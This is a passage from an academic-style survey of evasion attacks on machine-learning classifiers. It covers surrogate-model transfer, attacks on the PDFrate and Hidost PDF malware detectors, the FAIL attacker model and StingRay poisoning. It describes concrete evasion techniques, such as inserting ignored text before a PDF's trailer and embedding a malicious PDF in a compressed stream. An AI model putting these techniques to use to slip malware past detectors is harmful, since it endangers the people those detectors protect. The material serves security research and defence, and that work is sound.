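A surrogate also doesn't need to resemble the target internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input, but where one's internal representation is a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input does the same damage to both. If an attacker instead changes the internal representation of one network directly and applies the same change inside the other, the fraction of the damage that carries over is again a cosine. For a random rotation it averages zero, and with 512 internal dimensions its typical size is about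 0.035. Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the input transferred well between them, but attacks on internal layers mostly did not. An evasion attacker changes the input, so it does the attack little harm if ŵ looks nothing like w, as long as the two models respond similarly to inputs.

### Which surrogates transfer best

Demontis and colleagues tested their account with attackers who knew less than the one in the 2013 experiment. These attackers knew the features but had no access to the target's labels, and in most of the tests their surrogate used a different algorithm from the target's. The main task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The targets learned from 5,900 digits and the surrogates from 5,900 others. The tests covered six types of classifier, each in a complex version that could fit its training data closely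 and a simpler one, usually with stronger regularization.

As targets, the simpler versions had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack, which fits the ‖∇ℓ‖ term in the formula. Gradient size indicates vulnerability only within one type of classifier, since the complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model.

The simpler versions also made better surrogates on average, and attacks on them transferred about as well when Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogates on only a fifth of the surrogate data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that move when the training sample changes, so an attack on it is likely to climb a peak that the target doesn't have. A simple model has a smoother loss, so the attack has to make larger changes, but those changes are more likely to work on another model.

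The transferred attack also came closer to the error rate of an attack with perfect knowledge when the two gradients were more closely aligned. The main results held on Drebin too, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app, except for random forests. Random forests were easy to fool on the digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel slightly and some decision rules depended on tiny differences in one pixel. They were much more robust on Drebin, because adding a few features rarely affected all the trees.

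An attacker can't calculate the alignment without the target's gradient, so Demontis and colleagues advise using a strongly regularized surrogate. In the 2013 attack, Biggio and colleagues did the opposite, setting their SVM surrogates to penalize training errors heavily so that the surrogates would reproduce the target's labels. A smoother surrogate might have further narrowed the gap between this attack and one with perfect knowledge.

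A recent result also favors simple surrogates. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* compares surrogates in eight attacks on classifiers built from large language models. Inputs made using a logistic regression surrogate succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those made using boosted decision trees succeeded 50.1% of the time.

Much of the recent work on image classifiers examines whether the attacker should use a defended model as the surrogate, usually one trained on adversarial inputs. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attacks made on such a surrogate fooled four ordinary targets 76.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for an ordinary surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports better transfer from adversarially trained surrogates. *Shared Vulnerabilities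 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers the explanation that if a surrogate is sensitive to too many pixels, the attack may rely on some that the target smooths over or ignores.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models and found a different result for undefended targets. On CIFAR-10, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the error of these targets by an average of 71.43 percentage points, compared with 22.23 for the best of three defended surrogates. Against defended targets, the order was reversed, with undefended surrogates raising error by 2.54 points and defended ones by up to 9.00. The ImageNet results followed the same pattern.

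The size of the permitted change probably explains part of the disagreement. Jiang and Chen allowed each pixel on ImageNet to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and *Defense That Attacks* used the same limit, but Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 4. Jiang and Chen allowed 8 on CIFAR-10, and their defended surrogates also did far worse there than an ordinary one, at 29.1% and 24.9% against 83.9%. If attacks on smoother models need larger changes, as Demontis and colleagues observed, a defended surrogate should do best when the limit is large.

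An attacker would therefore like to know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by treating the choice of models as a game. Revealing whether the target was defended helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. The defender's best strategy in the game is to use a defended model most of the time, so the attacker can usually guess correctly.

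### When transfer fails

The 2013 surrogate shared its features, algorithm and source of data with the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how well attacks transfer as surrogate and target have less in common. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, covering every combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ordinary photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. They then attacked each detector and tried the altered images on the other 59. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

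Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were made for. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and the Carlini-Wagner attack 19.52%. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and target shared a property, with the other properties held fixed.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner |
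|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

How much an attacker gains from knowing a component therefore depends on the attack. Someone using AutoAttack would gain most from learning the architecture, while someone using the Carlini-Wagner attack would gain more from learning about the data. Pretraining had a large effect on both attacks, but Biggio and Roli's vector has no separate entry for it.

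The targets could still be vulnerable despite the low average success rate. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one altered version of an image worked, using only surrogates that had a different architecture from the target and lacked its full set of deepfakes. This raised the success rate to 64.48%. That figure is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to find out which version works, probably by querying the target.

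A mismatch between the surrogate and the target reduces an attack's success less for Android malware detectors. In *REPLICANT*, apps altered to evade a surrogate also evaded the target 44.7% of the time when the architectures differed and 42.5% when the feature sets differed. But the feature sets overlapped heavily, and one was a subset of another, so this result doesn't show how well an attack would transfer to a detector with unfamiliar features.

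Transfer can also fail because the attack fits the surrogate too closely. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that detects Windows malware, using a neural network trained on the forest's labels as the surrogate. An attack that took one large step along the surrogate's gradient had a success rate of 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for one that took ten smaller steps and recomputed the gradient each time. Alevcan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, because the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The ten-step attack's changes were also about 21% smaller on average, which could also explain the difference. Both success rates are probably slightly too high, because they count every misclassified input and the forest misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files.

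*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) gives a similar explanation for images. As an attack proceeds, the altered image drifts away from natural images into regions where different models can have very different boundaries. Further steps then fit the surrogate's quirks. The 2013 density term addressed the same problem by pulling the input back towards real benign files.

Some attacks transfer only in experiments, because the altered input could not exist in practice. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of network intrusion detectors, removing invalid examples cut the severity of transferred attacks by about half in the worst-affected cases. The PDF experiment avoided much of this problem by allowing only additions to the file.

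The cosine can be a poor guide. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports no significant correlation between gradient alignment and damage (a rank correlation of 0.20, p = 0.70). The differences in damage seem to have come from how one surrogate was fitted, so alignment may have had no real effect to predict. Jiang and Chen found a more basic limitation. Alignment at the original image did not track how the outcome changed for individual images, but alignment along the attack's path did. The formula uses only the gradients at the starting point, which can differ a lot from those a few steps later if the model is strongly curved.

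## PDFrate: what features, training data and algorithm each add

Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors they had trained themselves, whereas Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, a detector that Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou had designed and that ran on a public website. Anyone could submit a PDF and get back a score from 0% (benign) to 100% (malicious). Smutz and Stavrou had also published enough about PDFrate for outsiders to rebuild most of it. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* tested how much each part of this information helped an attacker.

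### Eight scenarios, four of them tested

Šrndić and Laskov divide a classifier into its feature set (F), its training data (T) and its classification algorithm with its settings (C). The name of a scenario lists the components the attacker knows well. In scenario FT, for example, the attacker knows the features and training data but not the algorithm. In scenario O, the attacker knows none of the three well. Two levels of knowledge for each component give eight scenarios.

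Šrndić and Laskov count an attacker's knowledge of a component as high if it gives a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete, and they concede that there is no strict criterion. Their F, T and C correspond to X, D and f in Biggio and Roli's notation. Šrndić and Laskov's scheme has no letter for the trained parameters, and no attacker in the study had them. Even the FTC attacker has to train a copy of PDFrate, so this attacker's knowledge is slightly less than perfect.

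The experiments covered only F, FC, FT and FTC. An attacker who doesn't know the features would have to infer them from the classifier's outputs, or measure how the outputs respond to changes in a file. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no way to do either, so they left the other four scenarios to future work.

### Rebuilding and fooling PDFrate

PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training files and considers 43 randomly chosen features at each split. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Its 202 features include keyword counts, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain objects in the file. PDFrate extracts them by searching the raw bytes for text patterns, without parsing the file as a PDF reader would.

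The public documentation described 135 of the features, which Šrndić and Laskov reimplemented. They refined their version by submitting test files and reading the metadata that PDFrate reported, so some of their knowledge of the features came from queries. They could change the values of 68 features, raising or lowering 35 of them but only raising the other 33.

To change these features, they left the malicious content as it was and inserted text between the table that lists a file's objects and the trailer at the end of the file. A PDF reader starts at the trailer and jumps to the table, skipping the inserted text, but PDFrate reads the whole file. Inserting "obj obj" raises PDFrate's count of that keyword by two. If the author's name has ten letters, inserting a second author field with a three-letter name usually changes the length PDFrate records from ten to three, because PDFrate tends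 to use the last field it finds.

Many features depend on each other, so the attacker rarely gets exactly the intended values. In one case the intended values were 918 "endobj" keywords, an empty author name and a negative file size. The finished file had 465 such keywords and an 11-character author name, and it had grown from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes. Šrndić and Laskov made all the changes they could and hoped the result would be close enough.

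The attacks started from 100 malicious files, and PDFrate scored 97 of them at 100%. All 100 came from PDFrate's training set, which should have made evasion harder. Attackers who knew the training data had 9,999 of the 10,000 files in that set. Attackers who didn't had a substitute set of the same size, with malware from VirusTotal and benign files from Google searches. Attackers who knew the algorithm trained a random forest with PDFrate's settings, and those who didn't trained an SVM with an RBF kernel.

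In the main attack, mimicry, the attacker gives a malicious file the same feature values as a benign file, as far as the 68 modifiable features allow. The attacker does this with 30 randomly chosen benign files, scores the results on the local model and submits only the best one to PDFrate. Knowing the algorithm affects only which of the 30 candidates the attacker submits, while knowing the training data affects that choice and also determines which benign files the attacker can imitate.

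Šrndić and Laskov also ran the 2013 gradient attack, with its density term, on the SVM in scenarios F and FT. This attack doesn't work on random forests. None of the attackers saw PDFrate's score for an altered file before the final submission.

### What the training data and the algorithm added

The table shows PDFrate's median scores for the altered files. A lower score is better for the attacker.

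| Scenario | Local model | Training data | Mimicry | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | SVM | Substitute | 42% | 34% |
| FC | Random forest | Substitute | 37% | Not applicable |
| FT | SVM | Original | Not stated | 29% |
| FTC | Random forest | Original | 28% | Not applicable |

The best attack that used only the features reached a median of 34%, and the attack with the most knowledge reached 28%. Šrndić and Laskov were surprised that the gap was only 6 points. They concluded that the training data and the algorithm are "helpful but not crucial", because an attacker can approximate both.

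However, this comparison changes the attack and the local model as well as the attacker's knowledge. The gradient attack beat mimicry in the two scenarios where Šrndić and Laskov ran both, so the FTC attacker knew more but probably used a weaker method. With mimicry throughout, going from F to FTC lowers the median by 14 points. A good attack on random forests might have widened the gap.

Some pairs in the table differ in only one component. Having the original training data improved the gradient attack by 5 points (from 34% to 29%) and mimicry with a random forest by 9 points (from 37% to 28%). Knowing the algorithm improved mimicry by 5 points when the attacker had substitute data. These differences are small for an experiment with 100 files. Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which complete knowledge of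 the target helped the attacker considerably more against classifiers that detect malicious crowdworkers.

How much the extra knowledge helps also depends on how low the score has to be. Smutz and Stavrou (2016) repeated the attacks on the live service with the same 100 files in *When a Tree Falls* and obtained similar scores. The counts below come from their results.

| Attack | Files scoring below 50% | Files scoring 25% or less |
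|---|---|---|
| F, mimicry | 72 | 2 |
| FC, mimicry | 85 | 7 |
| FT, mimicry | 74 | 10 |
| FTC, mimicry | 95 | 33 |
| F, gradient | 99 | 7 |
| FT, gradient | 99 | 4 |

If PDFrate flags everything from 50% up, the gradient attacker who knows only the features gets 99 files through, and more knowledge can hardly improve on that. If it flags everything above 25%, the same attacker gets 7 files through and the FTC attacker gets 33. At this stricter threshold, adding the algorithm to scenario F gets 5 more files through, adding the training data gets 8 more, and adding both gets 31 more, which exceeds the two separate gains combined. This is probably because the attacker needs both to build a copy of PDFrate that ranks the 30 candidates accurately.

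Smutz and Stavrou chose the 25% line so that PDFrate would label scores between 25% and 75% as "uncertain". A score in this range means that the trees disagree. Only about 1.6% of nearly 100,000 benign documents from a real network fell in this range. Šrndić expects this share to rise in practice, as new software produces PDFs that look less like the training data.

They also submitted the files from the FTC attack to a second PDFrate model, trained on over 100,000 documents that Smutz and Stavrou never published. Only 7 of the 100 files scored 25% or less, compared with 33 on the original model. Keeping the training data secret may have offered some protection, though the second model was also more accurate on ordinary files.

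### Knowing whether an attack will work

The original training data helped the attacker more with predicting PDFrate's score than with lowering it. The FC attacker, who had substitute data, got a median score of 18% on the local random forest, but PDFrate gave the same files 37%. The FTC attacker, who had the original data, got 29% locally and 28% from PDFrate. The original data lowered the PDFrate score by 9 points and cut the attacker's prediction error from 19 points to 1.

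Based on local scores, the FC attacker would think their files were better disguised than the FTC attacker's, when they were actually worse. This would matter little at a threshold of 50%, since both medians are well below it. At 25%, the FC attacker would expect most of the files to pass, but only 7 did in Smutz and Stavrou's repetition. An attacker who gets only one attempt, such as someone emailing a malicious PDF to a particular victim, would benefit a lot from a reliable prediction, because they could hold back a file that would fail. An attacker who can safely query the target needs the training data less, because one submission reveals the real score.

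Some of the FC attacker's optimism may come from the way mimicry selects files. Choosing the lowest of 30 local scores favors files that the local model misclassifies as benign. A copy trained on the original data makes fewer such mistakes.

The FTC attacker's copy is surprisingly accurate, given that it used only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and that training a random forest involves a lot of randomness. Leaving the other 67 features out of the documentation apparently did little to protect this model.

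Attackers with substitute data can't easily tell that their model is unreliable. The SVM trained on the substitute set was 99.5% accurate on files from that set, which is the only accuracy an attacker without the original data would have seen. It was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files, where guessing would give about 50%. It also classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before the attack had changed them.

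Even so, the gradient attack on this SVM brought PDFrate's median score down to 34%. The density term probably helped, since it doesn't depend on the SVM. The attack may also have benefited from information a real attacker wouldn't have, because Šrndić and Laskov rescaled the features using averages and standard deviations from the original training set.

### Retraining against the wrong attack

Smutz and Stavrou had considered evasion when they designed PDFrate. They expected an attacker to give the few most informative features random values typical of benign files. As a defense, they proposed altering some of the malicious training files in the same way and retraining the classifier on them.

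Šrndić and Laskov tested this defense on a local random forest trained on the original data. The retrained forest withstood the attack that Smutz and Stavrou had anticipated, but its accuracy on the mimicry files was below 10%. Retraining it on mimicry files instead made it withstand mimicry. The defense therefore works if the defender can predict the attack, but Šrndić and Laskov considered such prediction unrealistic.

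The anticipated attack worked when Šrndić and Laskov edited the feature values directly, but was ineffective when they had to produce actual PDFs. They could modify only five of the ten most important features, and each change had side effects on other features.

### Attackers who don't know the features

Šrndić and Laskov called knowledge of the features the main factor in PDFrate's insecurity. They saw "no other way" to protect such detectors than to hide a critical mass of that knowledge. But they showed only that knowing the features was enough for an attack. To show that it was necessary, they would have needed to test attackers who didn't know the features. Šrndić's thesis repeats most of this discussion but leaves out the advice to hide the features.

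Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested an attacker who has no list of features, no training data and no knowledge of the algorithm, but can see the target's score for any file. Their method evolves a malicious PDF over several generations:

1. Make 48 variants of the file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, taking the new objects from benign PDFs.
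2. Open each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that it still makes the same malicious network requests.
3. Submit the variants to the target and read their scores.
4. If no working variant passes as benign, keep the most promising ones, replace the broken ones and mutate them again, for up to 20 generations.

The method also reuses sequences of changes that worked on earlier files. It found an evasive variant for all 500 malicious files in the experiment, against both PDFrate and Hidost. Hidost is a nonlinear SVM that Šrndić and Laskov believed in 2013 to be robust. It checks whether a PDF contains each of 6,087 structural paths, such as /Root/Pages. On one desktop computer, the search averaged 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost.

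Inserting a single page object was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In one example, adding pages from a benign document lowered the score from 99.8% to 43%, mainly because the new pages contained 70 fonts. Malware authors rarely put text in their PDFs, so PDFrate had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware, but the attacker didn't need to know that PDFrate counts fonts.

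This result only partly fills the gap left by Šrndić and Laskov, because Xu and colleagues knew roughly what kind of features the targets used. They altered the objects in a PDF because both detectors examine its structure, and say they would have altered the scripts to evade a detector that analyzes JavaScript. Their attacker also had the target's scores, which the F, T and C scheme doesn't cover. The experiment is therefore closest to scenario O with query access added.

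The comparison also can't show how much knowing the feature list helped, because the attacks differed in too many other ways. The evolutionary attack could delete and replace content, while mimicry only inserted text that PDF readers ignore. Xu and colleagues attacked Šrndić and Laskov's local copy of PDFrate to avoid burdening the live service.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, later found a bug that made the attack's code evaluate the wrong feature values for Hidost. After they fixed it, Hidost withstood the attack on 16 of 100 files, where Xu and colleagues had reported none. A newer version of Hidost and an SVM that used PDFrate's 135 documented features each withstood it on only 2.

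When Tong and colleagues recorded only whether each of those 135 features was zero or not, the SVM withstood the attack on all 100 files and remained highly accurate on ordinary ones. The attacker had the same information and used the same method both times, so the difference came entirely from how the detector represented its features. A different attack might still have succeeded.

Tong and colleagues also retrained the detectors on files produced by the evolutionary attack. This raised the detectors' resistance to that attack to between 96% and 98% but left them vulnerable to others, much as Šrndić and Laskov had found with PDFrate. Tong and colleagues got better protection against a range of attacks by retraining on a simulated attack that could change any feature except those the malware needs to function.

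Attackers can evade PDFrate without seeing its scores, although Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might make their own attack infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) describes an attack that evaded both PDFrate and Hidost for the same 500 files using only accept-or-reject decisions. The attack alters a file at random and counts the steps until the detector accepts it and the steps until it stops working as malware. The file is a promising starting point if the first number is small compared with the second.

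With a stricter threshold for Hidost and a limit of 2,500 queries, Dang and colleagues' method succeeded on 62% of files. The method that uses scores succeeded on 50%, though they had switched off its reuse of earlier changes. Having the scores can't itself have been a disadvantage. They suspect that their search did better because it learned more from the sandbox.

Some attackers evaded PDFrate without knowing its feature list or querying it. The files that Xu and colleagues evolved against Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, or 77.6%, while the files evolved against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only 2 originals. Changing a PDF's structure also changes many of the counts that PDFrate relies on, but an attacker can change those counts without affecting the paths that Hidost checks. The bug may have distorted these numbers somewhat.

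Reverse mimicry, developed by Maiorca and colleagues, requires even less information about the target. The attacker hides malicious content in a benign PDF, changing its structure as little as possible, instead of disguising a malicious one. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files from each of three versions of this attack on the same PDFrate model. On average, 67% scored 25% or less, twice the rate for FTC mimicry. An attacker who knew little about PDFrate but a lot about the PDF format did better than one with a nearly exact copy of the detector.

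The most successful version, at 93%, placed a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a benign one. The website didn't decompress such content, but Smutz and Stavrou point out that organizations using PDFrate usually run it with software that does. Once extracted, the hidden file scored 97.6%. Some of the other files may not have been working malware, since Tong and colleagues confirmed malicious behavior in only 376 of 500 files from the version that injects JavaScript.

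An attacker may also be able to find out the features before trying to evade the classifier. Šrndić describes an attack by Liang and colleagues on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which began with no information about the classifier (scenario O). They reverse-engineered the part of the filter that runs on the user's computer, identified the algorithm and recovered 85% of the filter's 2,130 scoring rules, which moved them to scenario FC. They could then disguise 100 phishing pages by changing fewer than four features per page on average.

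### Newer PDF detectors

Many later detectors kept the features of PDFrate or Hidost and tried to make the training more robust. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a new detector with two of these: one from *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), which uses Hidost's features, and one from Tong and colleagues. The new detector treats a PDF as a graph of objects that refer to each other, and uses a language model to represent each object's contents.

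Liu and colleagues attacked each detector once with access to its gradients and once with only its scores. The table shows the share of files that each detector still classified correctly.

| Detector | Attacker has gradients | Attacker has scores |
|---|---|---|
| *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* | 0% | 81% |
| Tong and colleagues | 94% | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98% | 99% |

Access to the gradients made a large difference against the 2019 detector. Against the one from Tong and colleagues, the attacker with only scores did better than the one with gradients, so the gradient attack can't have found the best available evasion. The 94% is therefore not a worst-case result, and the 98% for the new detector may not be either. Both attacks changed the features directly and didn't produce working PDFs.

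Liu and colleagues used real files to test reverse mimicry. Their detector caught all of them, while the two older detectors caught somewhat more than half. It flagged 0.07% of benign files in the standard test set, compared with 4.96% for Tong and colleagues' detector. On a more varied collection, those rates rose to about 4.8% and 12.6%.

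## The FAIL model: measuring partial knowledge one dimension at a time

Every attacker that Šrndić and Laskov tested against PDFrate knew the same 135 features, so their experiments couldn't measure how much knowing the features helped. In 2018 Suciu and colleagues ran an evasion attack in which they also varied how much the attacker knew about the features. They call their model FAIL, after its four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage.

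### Four dimensions

Suppose the target classifier is produced by running a learning algorithm A on a set S* of labelled examples, and each input x has features x₁, x₂ and so on. FAIL describes an attacker with one quantity per dimension, and an evaluator sets each quantity by answering a few questions.

| Dimension | What the attacker has | Questions for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Features | R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable} | Which features could the defender keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
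| Algorithm | A′, the algorithm the attacker trains with | Does the attacker know the class of algorithm? Are the training procedure and the parameters secret? |
| Instances | S′, the labelled examples the attacker holds | Does the attacker know all or part of S*? Are the examples enough to train a good classifier? |
| Leverage | W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable} | Which features can the attacker change? What side effects do the changes have? |

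R, A′ and S′ roughly match X, f and D in Biggio and Roli's notation. But because R and S′ are sets, an evaluator can say that an attacker knows 60% of the features or holds 70% of the training data, whereas the hat in Biggio and Roli's notation only marks the attacker's version as approximate. Suciu and colleagues cover the trained parameters under the algorithm dimension instead of giving them their own.

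One of the systems in the paper predicts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited, using 72 features from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. An attacker can read these sources and can post tweets, but can't edit the databases, so W is much smaller than R. Posting tweets to raise the count of a word also raises the count of tweets. Features that the attacker can't write may then cancel out the effect of the ones they can.

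The dimensions aren't fully independent. If a text classifier uses rare words from its private training data as features, an attacker without the data can't list those features either.

### What earlier papers left unstated

Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to audit nine attacks and four defenses. For each attack, they checked whether the paper states the attacker's limits in each dimension and whether it tests the attack along that dimension. They recorded an implicit assumption when an attack needed something its paper never mentioned.

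The row for a 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner has two of these. The reasons come from the longer technical report by Suciu and colleagues.

| Dimension | Limits stated? | Tested? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | No | Not relevant | The attack needs every pixel, but the paper doesn't say so |
| Algorithm | Yes | Yes | The attacker knows the model and its parameters, and the paper also tests transfer to other models |
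| Instances | Not relevant | Not relevant | An attacker who has the model doesn't need its training data |
| Leverage | No | Not relevant | The attack may change any pixel, but the paper doesn't say so |

Both assumptions hold for an attacker who uploads an image file to a classifier, but not for one who puts a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's camera. The second attacker controls only part of the picture and may not know how the car crops it.

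Across the nine attacks, all but one of the implicit assumptions concern features or leverage. The exception is in the paper on the fast gradient sign method, an early attack on image classifiers. The paper assumes, without saying so, that the attacker knows the model. Papers can also state an assumption without testing it. Xu and colleagues' evolutionary attack on PDF detectors needs some benign files to start from, but they didn't test how many or what kind.

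The two questions about a defense are whether it hides something from the attacker and whether it limits what the attacker can do. Feature squeezing, a 2017 defense for image classifiers, removes detail from an image, such as by reducing the number of colors, so that small changes disappear.

| Dimension | Hides something? | Limits the attacker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Yes | Yes | The way it reduces the image is secret, and the remaining features are more robust |
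| Algorithm | No | No | It leaves the classifier as it was |
| Instances | No | No | It doesn't use the training data |
| Leverage | Yes | Yes | Coarser colors leave the attacker fewer features to change |

According to this row, some of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the defense reduces the image. An evaluator should therefore also test an attacker who knows this.

Feature squeezing also includes a detector for adversarial inputs, and the row has no place for it. Elsewhere in the paper, Suciu and colleagues count the detector as a constraint on the algorithm dimension, which contradicts the two "no" answers in the table. Like Biggio and Roli's original vector, FAIL has no separate place for a detector.

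### An attack on handwritten digits

For their evasion experiment, Suciu and colleagues used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues had published in 2016. It tries to make a network assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice while changing few pixels:

1. Compute the Jacobian, which gives the effect of each pixel on the network's output for each class.
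2. Find the pair of pixels that would do most to raise the output for the desired class and lower the others.
3. Change those two pixels.
4. Repeat until the network chooses the desired class or the attack reaches its limit on changes.

The target was a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It classified 98.95% of the validation images correctly. The experiment had eleven settings, with 100 attacks in each.

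To hide features, Suciu and colleagues cropped a frame of pixels from every image. The attacker trained a surrogate on the cropped images and ran the attack on them, and the researchers restored the original frame before testing the results on the target. To limit knowledge of the algorithm, they gave the surrogate one hidden layer fewer than the target, or half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. To limit knowledge of the training data, they gave the attacker either 70% of the target's examples, or 80% of them plus other examples from the same distribution. To limit leverage, they discarded any changes the attack made in a border around the image.

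The table gives success rates in percent. Perceived success is the rate on the attacker's own model, the surrogate. The last column covers all 100 attempts, including those that failed on the surrogate.

| Setting | Perceived success | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge (white-box) | 80 | 80 |
| Features: "32%" | 67 | 3 |
| Features: "62%" | 86 | 7 |
| Algorithm: shallower surrogate | 99 | 10 |
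| Algorithm: narrower surrogate | 82 | 20 |
| Data: 70% of the training set | 93 | 18 |
| Data: 80% plus others, 45,000 in total | 90 | 18 |
| Data: 80% plus others, 50,000 in total | 96 | 19 |
| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80 | 4 |
| Leverage: can change 41% | 80 | 34 |
| Leverage: can change 62% | 80 | 80 |

The paper describes the two feature settings as hiding 32% and 62% of the features, with frames 3 and 6 pixels wide, but these percentages are probably the share of the image that the attacker could still see. Removing a 3-pixel frame from a 28-by-28 image leaves 22 × 22 = 484 of the 784 pixels, or 62%, and removing a 6-pixel frame leaves 256, or 33%. On that reading, the attacker who saw 62% of the image succeeded 7% of the time, and the one who saw about a third succeeded 3% of the time. With 100 attacks per setting, this difference could easily be chance.

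### Why perceived success stays high

JSMA uses the surrogate's derivatives and checks the surrogate's output after each change, so it can continue until the surrogate produces the desired output. This loop doesn't involve the target, so perceived success measures how easy the surrogate is to fool, and a poor copy may be easier to fool than the original. The perceived success rate was 99% for the shallow surrogate and 93% for the one trained on 70% of the data, compared with 80% for the target itself. In six of the seven settings where the attacker had to train a surrogate, they would have been more confident than the attacker who knew everything.

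To fool the target, the altered pixels have to matter to the target as well. JSMA is badly suited to this because it picks the few pixels with the largest effect on one particular network and stops as soon as that network's prediction changes, which leaves no margin for differences between the two models. On average, the attacks with surrogates changed the images at least as much as the white-box attack did. Changes of that size were usually enough to fool the target when the attacker knew which pixels to pick.

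The leverage results have a different cause. Perceived success was 80% in all three settings, the same as in the white-box attack, so the attacker apparently ran the ordinary attack without knowing that some changes would be lost. An attacker who knew about the border could have searched for changes inside it, which would probably have lowered perceived success and might have raised success on the target. These settings therefore combine a limit on what the attacker can change with ignorance of that limit.

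An attacker could get a more realistic estimate by training a second surrogate separately and testing the altered images on it. None of the attackers in the experiment did this.

### How much the hidden pixels mattered

Suciu and colleagues concluded that hiding features reduced the attack's success more than anything else. Among attackers with incomplete knowledge, success rates were lowest in the two settings that hid features, but those attackers lacked the target's trained parameters as well as part of the image.

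No setting covers an attacker who has all the features, all the training data and the right architecture but has to retrain the network from a different random start. The closest settings are the narrower surrogate and the three with incomplete training data, where success was between 18% and 20%. If success with retraining alone were about 20%, losing the parameters would account for 60 points of the drop and hiding part of the image for another 13 to 17. Those surrogates had other handicaps too, so success with retraining alone could be higher, and hiding features would then account for more of the drop.

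The leverage settings also suggest that the outer frame of the image was not very important. An attacker who had the target's parameters, but whose changes took effect only in the middle 62% of the image, still succeeded 80% of the time. The attacker who could see only that middle part and had to train a surrogate on it succeeded 7% of the time. The outer pixels of an MNIST image are almost always blank, so hiding them removes little information about the digit.

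The same problem affects the paper's conclusion about training data. Suciu and colleagues write that success falls sharply when the attacker has fewer of the target's examples. Those attackers succeeded 18% or 19% of the time, but they also lacked the exact network. The attackers with the shallower and narrower surrogates lacked it too. They had the full training set, since each setting limited only one dimension, but succeeded only 10% and 20% of the time.

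Papernot and colleagues had earlier reported success rates above 80% for a black-box attack and found that the surrogate's architecture hardly mattered. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training set, which Papernot's attacker built by generating synthetic inputs and querying the target for their labels. This produced a much closer copy of the target. An attacker who can query the target may therefore make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

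### Two results from poisoning

The paper's main attack, StingRay, is a poisoning attack. The attacker takes training examples that already have the desired label, gives them some features of a chosen input, and gets them into the target classifier's training data so that the classifier later mislabels that input.

On an image classifier, more knowledge didn't always help. An attacker with 70% of the training set would have succeeded against 76% of the chosen images by launching every attack, compared with 74% for an attacker with full knowledge. Another attacker did worse with 50,000 examples, some from outside the target's training set, than with 45,000 (62% versus 69%). Suciu and colleagues suggest that the larger set led the attacker to build on examples that the target had never seen. With only 100 chosen images, these differences are too small to establish the pattern.

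Hiding features had a much larger effect on attacks against the Android detector Drebin. StingRay succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge, 12% when the surrogate had 60% of the features, and 3% when it had 20%. In the two limited cases, the attackers had expected 77% and 79%. This is better evidence that secrecy helps than the digit results, because Drebin's hidden features included some that the detector really used. But StingRay is a poisoning attack, and an evasion attack on Drebin wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

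### Why partial knowledge was enough against PDFrate

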